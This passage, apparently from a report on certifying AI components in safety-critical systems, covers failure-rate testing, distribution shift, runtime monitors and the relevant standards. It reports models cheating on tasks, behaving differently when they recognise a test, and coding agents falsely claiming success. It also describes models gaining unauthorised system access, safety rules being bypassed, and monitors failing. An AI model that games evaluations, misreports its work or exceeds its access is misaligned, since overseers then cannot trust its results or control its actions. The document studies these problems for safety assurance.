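In 1993 Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid these long test times and found none. Testing many copies at once helps, but 10,000 copies would still need 34 years to reach 3 billion hours. Testers can also record how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults, and then project the trend forward. They found that this also requires far too much testing at the failure rates that life-critical systems need. Combining several versions of a program doesn't help either, since nobody can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

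Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about it. Under a common way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, could strengthen a claim somewhat, but not by several orders of magnitude.

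A large aircraft fleet may eventually accumulate enough flight hours to support a claim of a very low failure rate, but the regulator has to decide long before then whether to let the aircraft fly.

### What earlier confidence can add

An engineer who has watched a careful team build a program has some reason to trust it before testing begins. Bayesian inference combines this earlier confidence with test results. The engineer assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then revises these probabilities as the tests proceed. Few people can honestly specify their starting probabilities in such detail, and choosing them for convenience can determine the result.

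Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, requires only a partial statement of the engineer's beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the PFD is no worse than 1 in 10,000. The method then uses the set of starting probabilities that gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit this statement.

Suppose the target is 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic choice places the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. It places the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a component misses the target but is as hard as possible to catch. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the component meets its target is at least

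(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This calculation reaches 95% confidence after about 830 demands, compared with 3,000 for the ordinary calculation. If the engineer starts with only 50% confidence, it takes about 3,270 demands, so weak earlier evidence does not reduce the testing needed. Even strong earlier evidence does not reduce it enough to make the strictest targets practical to test. An engineer who was already 90% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10 billion hours would still need 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in a billion hours.

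A stronger starting claim would help more. If engineers can justify 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous flaws, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously because of one, however long the fleet flies. This may describe what strict development achieves for aircraft software better than any hourly failure rate does. The claim suits neural networks poorly because they will almost certainly misread some images.

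### Tests that resemble real use

All these calculations assume that testers draw their cases from the operational profile, the mix of conditions that occurs in use. Suppose the robot-arm camera misses 1 in 1,000 people on a dry floor and 1 in 20 on a wet, reflective floor, and that the testers photographed only dry floors. If 5% of real demands occur on wet floors, the true PFD is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345,

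more than three times the measured figure. A million more photographs of dry floors would not reveal the problem.

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between training or test data and the data met in real use. Lohn measured its effect by testing five image networks on 1,000 photographs. He damaged the photographs in ten ways, including blurring, darkening, adding noise and covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. Accuracy usually declined gradually. Many small patches reduced it more than one large patch covering the same area, so falling snow might be worse than a post in front of the lens. Networks that performed well under changes in brightness did not always perform well under noise.

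The networks are old, and Lohn used his results to argue that AI is less brittle than critics claim. But even a gradual decline can matter for a failure-rate target. A fall in accuracy from 99.95% to 99.5% would hardly show on a graph, yet it makes failures ten times as frequent, the difference between one SIL and the next.

Lohn suggests that certifiers could sort conditions by how far they are from the training data, estimate how often each group occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. The wet-floor calculation is a simple case. It is weak because someone has to know that floors are wet 5% of the time, and nobody can list all the other unfamiliar conditions.

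Kläs and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs by assuming that the component always fails on them. Their network is meant for German roads, but a car may cross into France or meet a newly designed sign. From fleet data and expert judgement, they estimate that 5 in 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, which reduces the failure rate allowed in testing from 2 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. If the target were 1 in 10,000, failures on unfamiliar inputs would exceed it even if the network recognised every German stop sign.

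Mistakes in the test data have a similar effect. If 1 in 1,000 labels is wrong, and each wrong label might hide a missed sign, the system is allowed fewer than 64 misses in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149. Adding images with equally unreliable labels doesn't remove this uncertainty.

Language models are harder to grade than cameras, because a wrong answer may be well written and partly true. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on tasks. An automated grader marked some runs as cheating, and peralice at first suspected that the grader was faulty, but then looked more closely and found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. A less persistent tester might have recorded these runs as successes.

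The test cases must also be independent. A car approaching a stop sign may photograph it 100 times, so 100,000 images might show only 1,000 signs. If the network tends to recognise a sign in all its images or in none, the developers have effectively run 1,000 tests. Even a perfect score would then show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, which is not enough for the target in the example.

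### Systems that change after testing

A test result applies to the model version tested. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Nobody could have predicted the second rate from the first.

Suppose the hospital's model suggests 20 doses a day and the supplier replaces it every two months. Each version then handles about 1,200 requests. Even if the pharmacist finds no dangerous errors, the hospital can claim only that the rate of such errors is at most about 1 in 400 before the evidence goes out of date. It could replay old requests to each new version, or insist on a contract that freezes the model. Conservative Bayesian inference would let it carry over some confidence from the previous version, but someone would have to justify how much, and two versions of a language model may differ in ways their developer doesn't know about.

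A frozen camera network avoids most of this problem. Its surroundings may still change, for example if the factory issues new uniforms.

### People who choose the inputs

People walk towards the robot arm at random times, but attackers choose how to word their requests. A filter could block all 3,000 requests in a test and then let through every request that uses a wording invented the following week.

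Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in 2025 that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. This is useful progress, but the time needed measures only how much work an attack takes. To turn it into a PFD, the developer would also need to know how many people will try, how skilled they are, and how quickly they will share a method that works.

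Lohn treats vulnerability to attack as partly separate from certification. A car enthusiast can easily drain a vehicle's brake fluid, but people don't consider cars brittle for that reason, and the law also deters attackers. This argument is reasonable for the robot-arm camera, because the factory can keep intruders out, but much weaker for a filter on a public chatbot, because attacks are the demands the filter exists to stop.

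### Models that recognise a test

A relay behaves the same way on a test bench as in a plant if the conditions match, but a language model may pick up clues that it is being tested and answer differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers this problem among other results from pre-release tests of models. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控?* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one of these tests. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that many of the properties that allow a misbehaving AI agent to be caught are weakening.

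A model that recognises tests could make its failure rate look much lower than it is. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 real demands, but recognises 96% of tests and never fails on those. Testers would see failures in 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 of tests, or 1 in 2,500. The model would pass a 300-demand test 89% of the time. A component that failed on 1 in 100 test demands would pass only 5% of the time. Running more tests would estimate the 1 in 2,500 rate more precisely, but would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

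This is an extreme case, because a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant figure. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in automated audits and found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. If awareness prevented every failure in that 43%, the measured failure rate would be a little over half the true one. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

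In another experiment, telling models that they were being tested reduced cheating much more in one model than in the other. peralice added a line to a task to tell the agent that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial environment.

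Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report nearly the opposite for six models, all of which did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

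The error could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Testers can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin, because they don't know its direction in advance. They can compare test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, or use auditors' methods for finding behaviour that a model conceals. Comparison with real use works best for fairly common failures, because rare ones provide too few cases.

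### Estimating failures too rare to see

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways to estimate how often a language model will fail rarely seen tests without waiting for the failures to happen, using small models. In the first, importance sampling, testers choose inputs that are more likely to cause the failure and give each result less weight to compensate. The camera's testers could take half their pictures on wet floors, which make up 5% of real demands, and count each miss there as a tenth of a miss. The second approach extrapolates from the numbers inside the model. Both were more accurate than drawing random inputs, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

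A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that produces a dangerous answer once in a million attempts will almost certainly look safe to a tester who asks it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability of a dangerous answer to each question. It found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows, which makes it possible to forecast the worst case in a much larger set. The forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times as large as the one tested, so a developer who tests 3,000 questions might be able to forecast the worst case among 3 million.

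This would be a large saving if it held in practice. But the forecast depends on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers, so an unfamiliar topic or a determined attacker would invalidate it. A model that behaves differently under test would also remain a problem.

Developers can also count failures in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent, for instance, deleted a test it could not convert and then announced that it had converted the whole set. With so many sessions, chance would shift a figure of 2% by only about 0.3 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether these sessions resemble those of other users, since they came from a public collection and from the researchers' own organisation.

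Counts of very rare failures are less reliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic later found the fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as severe.

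The ratio of 4 cases to 481 million transcripts, about 1 in 120 million, isn't a useful failure rate. All four cases came from tests by one outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. The model probably had no comparable opportunity in most of the other transcripts. To calculate a PFD, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs in which the model could have gained such access.

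### Which targets testing can support now

Testing is most convincing for a frozen component with one narrow job. The makers of the robot-arm camera could record several thousand separate approaches by different people, in the lighting and on the floors of the actual factory, and have two people check every label. If the camera misses nobody in 3,000 approaches, they can reasonably claim a PFD of about 1 in 1,000, the strict end of SIL 2. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would still take a manageable number of tests, but the makers would also have to show that wrong labels and unforeseen conditions together affect well under 1 in 10,000 demands. That will be very difficult outside a tightly controlled space.

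For functions that work continuously, the number of units matters most. A trial with 100 units can support SIL 1 in four months, and one with 1,000 units can support SIL 2 in the same time. A manufacturer with 10,000 identical units could gather enough evidence for SIL 3, but only by putting them all into service first, with other protection in place until the evidence was complete. Testing cannot show that a product meets the aviation target of one in a billion before the product enters service.

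Testing can measure a general-purpose language model's failure rate on a stated task. If the hospital freezes the model, limits it to adult patients, and has pharmacists check 3,000 typical requests without finding a dangerous dose, it has reasonable evidence for a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 on that ward. This result would not apply to children, to another hospital with different patients, or to the next version of the model. Testing can't yet support a PFD for a filter that faces determined attackers, or for a model whose behaviour under test may differ from its behaviour in use by an unknown amount.

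## Giving the high level to a monitor instead of the AI model

Neither testing nor review can show that a neural network meets the strictest targets, so designers can leave the network at a low integrity level and add a monitor. This is a separate and much simpler component that they build to a high level. The monitor blocks the network's unsafe outputs or brings the system to a safe state.

Control engineers have used this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within limits that the 747 could handle. NASA researchers Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) describe Simplex as an emerging way to bring machine learning into aircraft operations.

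### One cycle of operation

The standards body ASTM names the parts of such a system in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the airspace it may use. In every cycle, an input manager checks the sensor readings for consistency and passes them to the monitor, which compares the drone's position and speed with fixed limits. If both are within the limits, a switch sends the network's commands to the motors. Otherwise, it sends commands from a recovery function, here a conventional autopilot that makes the drone brake and hover.

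The monitor has to act early because recovery takes time. Suppose the drone flies straight at the fence at 20 metres per second. The position reading takes 0.1 seconds to reach the monitor, the monitor and switch take another 0.1 seconds, and the autopilot takes 0.1 seconds to issue its first command. The drone covers 6 metres in that time. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes 4 seconds and 40 metres, so the monitor must intervene at least 46 metres before the fence. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard called the fence a "hard limit" and the earlier line where the monitor intervenes a "soft limit".

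Designers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The system switches to the backup at the edge of this region, which may be well before the network does anything that looks dangerous.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the revision of that standard, states that the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function all need the level that the network's job requires, for example level A. The designers must also find a suitable monitor and recovery function for each condition in which the network will operate, or forbid operation in that condition.

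Some designs put less of this burden on the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that compute an escape path during operation and can return to the last path found safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup, so the backup may itself be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The program that checks the paths and its model of how the aircraft moves still have to be correct.

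### The arithmetic of a monitored system

The rate at which unsafe outputs get past the monitor is

rate of unsafe outputs × probability that the monitor misses an output, given that it is unsafe.

If the network steers the drone toward the fence once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those events, the drone will cross the fence about once in a million hours.

The words "given that it is unsafe" matter a great deal. Suppose the robot-arm camera network overlooks a person once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor with its own camera misses 1 in 100 people on dry floors. Multiplying these figures gives one undetected person in 100,000 hours. But suppose half of the network's errors occur on wet, reflective floors, where the monitor misses 1 in 5 people. Its chance of missing a person whom the network has overlooked is then

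0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.105,

and both will overlook someone about once in 9,500 hours, ten times as often as the simple calculation suggests.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Designers rarely know this conditional probability. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to do without it when one channel is very simple. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of flaws. Its target was a PFD of 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design contains no dangerous flaw at all.

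Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely the simple channel is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would make it fail. They call this probability p_B, and the complex channel's PFD p_A. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel fails. The pair then fails on a fraction p_A of demands, and since this case has probability p_B,

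probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B.

Unlike the multiplication that the experiments on separately written programs ruled out, this one doesn't assume that the two channels fail independently. It already allows for an imperfect simple channel whose failures coincide completely with the complex channel's. A flaw in the simple channel is a fixed fact about its design, so once p_A is known, learning that the flaw exists does not change the chance that the complex channel will fail on the next demand.

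In practice, the assessors don't know either probability exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the complex channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of the simple channel may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such shared causes. With 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B, they get

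0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or 2 failures in 100,000 demands. Better channels would not help much, because C alone contributes half of this. British assessors commonly refuse to accept any claim below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, partly because of such shared causes.

The result is an average over what the assessors believe. Leaving C aside, they see a 99% chance that the simple channel is perfect and a 1% chance that the plant may have no better protection than the complex channel alone. The 1% is also a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby would base it on formal proof, analysis and failure-free testing, but they acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

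For a monitor that watches a continuously working system, the bound becomes

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + (failure rate of the main channel × probability that the monitor is imperfect),

where M covers failures of shared parts such as sensors. The main channel can be a neural network if its failure rate can be measured. An ordinary image network cannot serve as the monitor, because its probability of imperfection is close to 1 and the bound gives no credit for it.

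### Assuring the system and not the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) base a general approach to AI on guards, their usual word for monitors. They would treat a learned component as untrusted, because nobody yet understands it well enough to support a strong claim, and rely on the rest of the system for safety. They point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings.

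Guarded systems can be divided into two kinds. In an "assuredly guarded" system, the guard uses no AI, such as a drone whose conventional navigation system enforces the geofence. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard itself depends on AI, usually to perceive its surroundings. Designers can sometimes move a product into the assured group by changing what it does. A driverless shuttle bus on a public road needs AI to recognise other road users, but one on its own fenced track may not.

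Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defence in depth because one guard is rarely enough. A nuclear plant has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range without shutting it down, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system must meet the strictest target, but the limitation system makes costly shutdowns rarer.

They suggest a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main AI system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A conventional emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A second AI system, designed to be cautious, could treat the object as an unknown obstruction and change lanes earlier. This second system would keep emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, but the designers would not rely on it for the car's strictest safety claim.

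Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to judge how safe a system is separately from how confident they are in that judgement. For example, an assessor might judge that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, and be 95% confident in that judgement. Adding a different AI system probably improves a car's safety more than it improves the assessors' confidence, while a highly assured guard improves both.

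Littlewood and Rushby combine the two kinds of figure by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that p_B is below 1 in 10,000. They can then be 85% sure that the pair's PFD is below 1 in 100 million. The system could still be far worse, because 15% doubt remains, so the PFD figure is not enough by itself. Such confidence percentages are also hard to obtain. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) apply Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, and they list measuring confidence among its remaining limitations.

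In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge engineers to use AI safely instead of pursuing safe AI. They want regulation to target the deployed system and to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications.

Improving the model also helps, because its rate of unsafe outputs is one of the two factors in the arithmetic. A developer who halves that rate through better training also halves the harm, provided the monitor still catches the same share of unsafe outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept in the longer report that both approaches have merit.

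### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required anything the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. They wrote the rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a tool turned it into a program. The program used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network used.

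The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenarios, the network violated the safety requirement 31 times without giving any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of the 29, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had vanished. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

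This is a useful result for such a simple program, but the sample is small. With 2 misses in 31, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 21%. At the upper end, the monitor would make undetected failures only about five times rarer. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs, or one needless emergency stop in every 28 drives if each run were a drive.

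In both missed cases, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor can apply that rule only if it has data on which objects really are pedestrians. The simulator provides this data, but a car on the road would need a second way to recognise people.

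They also argue that ASIL decomposition would let carmakers use a hard-to-verify network in an ASIL D function if they paired it with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified way to reach a safe state. The decomposition rules don't support this. A monitor rated B would need a network rated B, so the carmaker would still have to verify the network. A network developed under only ordinary quality management would need a monitor rated D. The rules also require the monitor to meet the safety requirement by itself. This monitor can't, because it reads the network's output and cannot detect a pedestrian the network never reported.

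### Where a monitor stops working

The geofence works well because position is easy to measure and the rule is easy to state. A monitor has no similarly independent way to check perception. To detect that a network has missed a pedestrian, the monitor would have to locate pedestrians itself, which is the same task the network performs. If the monitor instead checks the planned steering against the network's own map of the surroundings, it will approve a path through anyone missing from the map.

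A radar that detects objects without recognising them avoids some of this difficulty, but it supports only crude responses such as emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing automatic brakes prevented some rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent crashes between cars crossing paths at a junction. They suggest several specialised guards, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. Another simple component would have to recognise which conditions apply.

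A monitor can also implement a bad rule correctly. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, so it registered the aircraft's real roll rates as a failed data connection and triggered an automatic reset. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor did what its designers had specified, so a formal proof of its program would not have prevented the incident.

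Some systems cannot easily reach a safe state. A reactor can shut down and a robot arm can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its recovery function must be a working flight controller. Some drones can hover, but only until the battery runs out. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier monitors for autonomous vehicles mainly checked immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle could still complete its mission within its remaining budget. A drone whose monitor repeatedly turned it back from a fence could run out of power before it got home.

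False alarms can undo the benefit. Suppose the hospital's model suggests 20 doses a day, 1 in 1,000 of them dangerous, and a checker wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The pharmacist will see about one false alarm a day and at most one real alarm every 50 days, and may well start dismissing every alarm. ASTM's 2017 edition warned that nuisance alarms undermine users' confidence in the system.

Designers may also suppress a monitor in advance. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to discard its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and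 Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to trigger false alarms.

### When the checker is another AI model

Conventional software can check some of a language model's work. A short program can block any dose above the maximum for the drug and the patient's weight, whichever model suggested it. The program is simple enough to be possibly perfect, but only at enforcing that rule. It will allow a dose below that maximum that is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, unless someone adds a rule for kidney function.

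No comparable rule can determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is misleading, or whether an explanation would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking such systems will usually involve more AI. They call for AI checkers that differ from the monitored systems and are demonstrably more reliable.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose that before an AI agent takes a consequential action, such as installing a software patch, a separate model called the Predictor should estimate the probable benefits and harms. Software would then compare these estimates with thresholds that people have set, and allow the action, ask for more checks or human approval, or fall back on something safer. The Predictor's training would not reward it for the effects of its predictions, which should remove an incentive to manipulate people. The paper gives no measured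 miss rate for this design.

If the Predictor works as intended, it has no aims of its own, which removes one reason a checker might fail. It could still be wrong. Nobody could plausibly claim that a learned model is perfect, so the Predictor would get no credit under Littlewood and Rushby's bound. Its developers would have to measure how often it misses an unsafe action, which would be difficult because language models are hard to test and different models tend to make the same mistakes. A high integrity level for the Predictor would therefore need the same kind of evidence that was missing for the agent.

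A third model added to check the second would need checking too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept guards that use AI, but want simpler systems to guard them in turn, until the last guard is conventional software with strong assurance. Conventional software can often guard an agent's actions. Lu and Bengio's design includes a harness, software that controls which tools, permissions and network connections the agent has. An engineer can state and verify a rule such as "connect only to these three addresses", and the rule holds however the agent reasons.

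The harness, including its configuration, would then need the high level. In Anthropic's security tests, a configuration mistake connected models to the internet. A harness also can't judge the content of an answer that the model is permitted to give. If the words themselves are harmful, the last safeguard is still a learned filter or a human reader.

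## How machinery and road-vehicle standards grade AI components

Standards bodies for machinery and road vehicles have begun to write rules on what evidence developers must provide when a learned component is the last safeguard. Most of the new documents are meant to be used alongside existing standards, and few assign the AI model its own SIL or ASIL.

### Grading the part that AI plays

TR 5469, the technical report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, gives an example of a classification with two axes. One axis is the usage level, which depends on the part the AI plays in a safety function:

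| Usage level | Part the AI plays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system, which can act on it automatically | Camera network that stops a robot arm |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | Network that warns technicians of a worn relay |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can decide automatically | Language model that writes the vessel's shutdown program |
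| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | Language model that writes a display of relay wear |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Network that runs the vessel's feed pump |
| D | Is outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it | Network that forecasts electricity bills on an isolated computer |

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on how far existing safety standards can cover the AI. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with those standards alone. A linear formula with a few hand-set parameters would usually be in this class. In class II, the standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III, nobody knows of suitable methods.

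Combining class and usage level gives three possible outcomes. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level, and classes II and III can do so at level D. At levels A1 to C, class II technology needs an "appropriate set of requirements" in addition to existing standards, while class III has no known way to reduce risk sufficiently. Any AI used at levels A1 to C must also finish learning before it enters service.

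The robot-arm camera is at level A1 because its output stops the arm. The mathematical libraries that run its network are class I. The trained network is class II if its engineers can find adequate methods for this factory, and class III if they can't. The same network might therefore be class II under fixed indoor lighting and class III on a building site in the rain.

The network that runs the vessel's feed pump is at level C, and probably in class II. It has no safety function and no SIL, but it can change how often the pressure reaches the limit. Suppose it runs the plant harder, so that overpressure occurs once a year instead of once in ten years. The relief valve and the alarm still reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000, so the automatic shutdown must now fail on no more than 5 in 10,000 demands, instead of 5 in 1,000. This raises the shutdown function from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

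Designers can also change the usage level by changing the system around the AI. If a pressure-sensitive mat provides all the protection the robot arm needs, the camera becomes an extra whose failure is not critical, and it moves from A1 to C. This has the same effect as giving the high integrity level to a conventional monitor.

The usage level is supposed to change the evidence required of the model, since class II has a separate set of requirements for each level from A1 to C. TR 5469 leaves engineers to work out what each set contains. They divide developing and running the AI into three stages: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from the data and from human experts, and producing outputs. For each stage, they choose desirable properties, methods for demonstrating them, and criteria for accepting the results.

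For the robot-arm camera, one desired property of the data might be that the images represent the factory's floors. The engineers could require at least 2,000 images of each type of floor. At the learning stage, they might want the network to recognise people regardless of the background, and test it on pictures with the backgrounds swapped. At the output stage, they might require an answer within a tenth of a second. They then need an overall argument that connects these criteria to a general principle, such as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable.

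The SIL is not one of the axes, so a camera that protects workers from a bruise is in the same cell as one that protects them from being crushed. Steimers and Bömer's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 article from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardization (KAN), criticised a draft of the report because the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the application.

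They also objected that the technology class depends only on whether a technology complies with existing or future standards, and not on the technology's own features. This is close to circular, because engineers turn to TR 5469 when existing standards don't cover AI. The published version does describe several such features as "of high relevance" to the classification, including how transparent the model is and how complex its surroundings are. But it gives no rule for how these features should move a component from one cell to another.

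Engineers can fix the first omission by using both schemes, taking the SIL from the hazard analysis under IEC 61508 and using the grid to decide which additional methods the AI needs. The combination still has no rule for how much more evidence about the model engineers need for SIL 3 than for SIL 1.

### The successor in three parts

TR 5469 is a technical report, so manufacturers can't claim to comply with it as they can with a standard. ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. The Serbian standards institute's project page shows that ISO and IEC deleted the original single-document project on 6 May 2024. They registered a new Part 1 the same day, and the work now has three parts.

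Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples of application. All three cover using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from an AI-controlled system, and using AI to develop safety functions. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

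Part 3 was still an ISO/IEC committee draft in April 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project in its catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*.

The stated scope of Part 1 doesn't mention SILs. DIN adds that engineers should use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards, so the SIL would presumably come from those. It is unclear whether Part 1 will require stronger evidence about a model as the SIL rises. This also matters for IEC 61508, whose draft third edition accepts class II technology only with additional requirements from another document.

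### Harm with nothing broken

A car can hit a pedestrian even when all its hardware and software work as designed, because its cameras and software are not good enough to detect a person in heavy rain. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover this case. The case falls under ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers performance limits and specification gaps that lead to dangerous behaviour under certain conditions.

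*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW dealt with these standards when it developed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The paper gives potholes as an example of a gap. Under ISO 26262, engineers consider potholes only if the description of the car's function includes a requirement such as slowing down for bad roads, because without that requirement a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned.

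They see a deeper problem with the assumption that developers will fix every error they find. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within 1 metre. No current perception system can do this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. ISO 26262 allows for a small remaining probability of failure in hardware that wears out, but it has no comparable allowance for perception.

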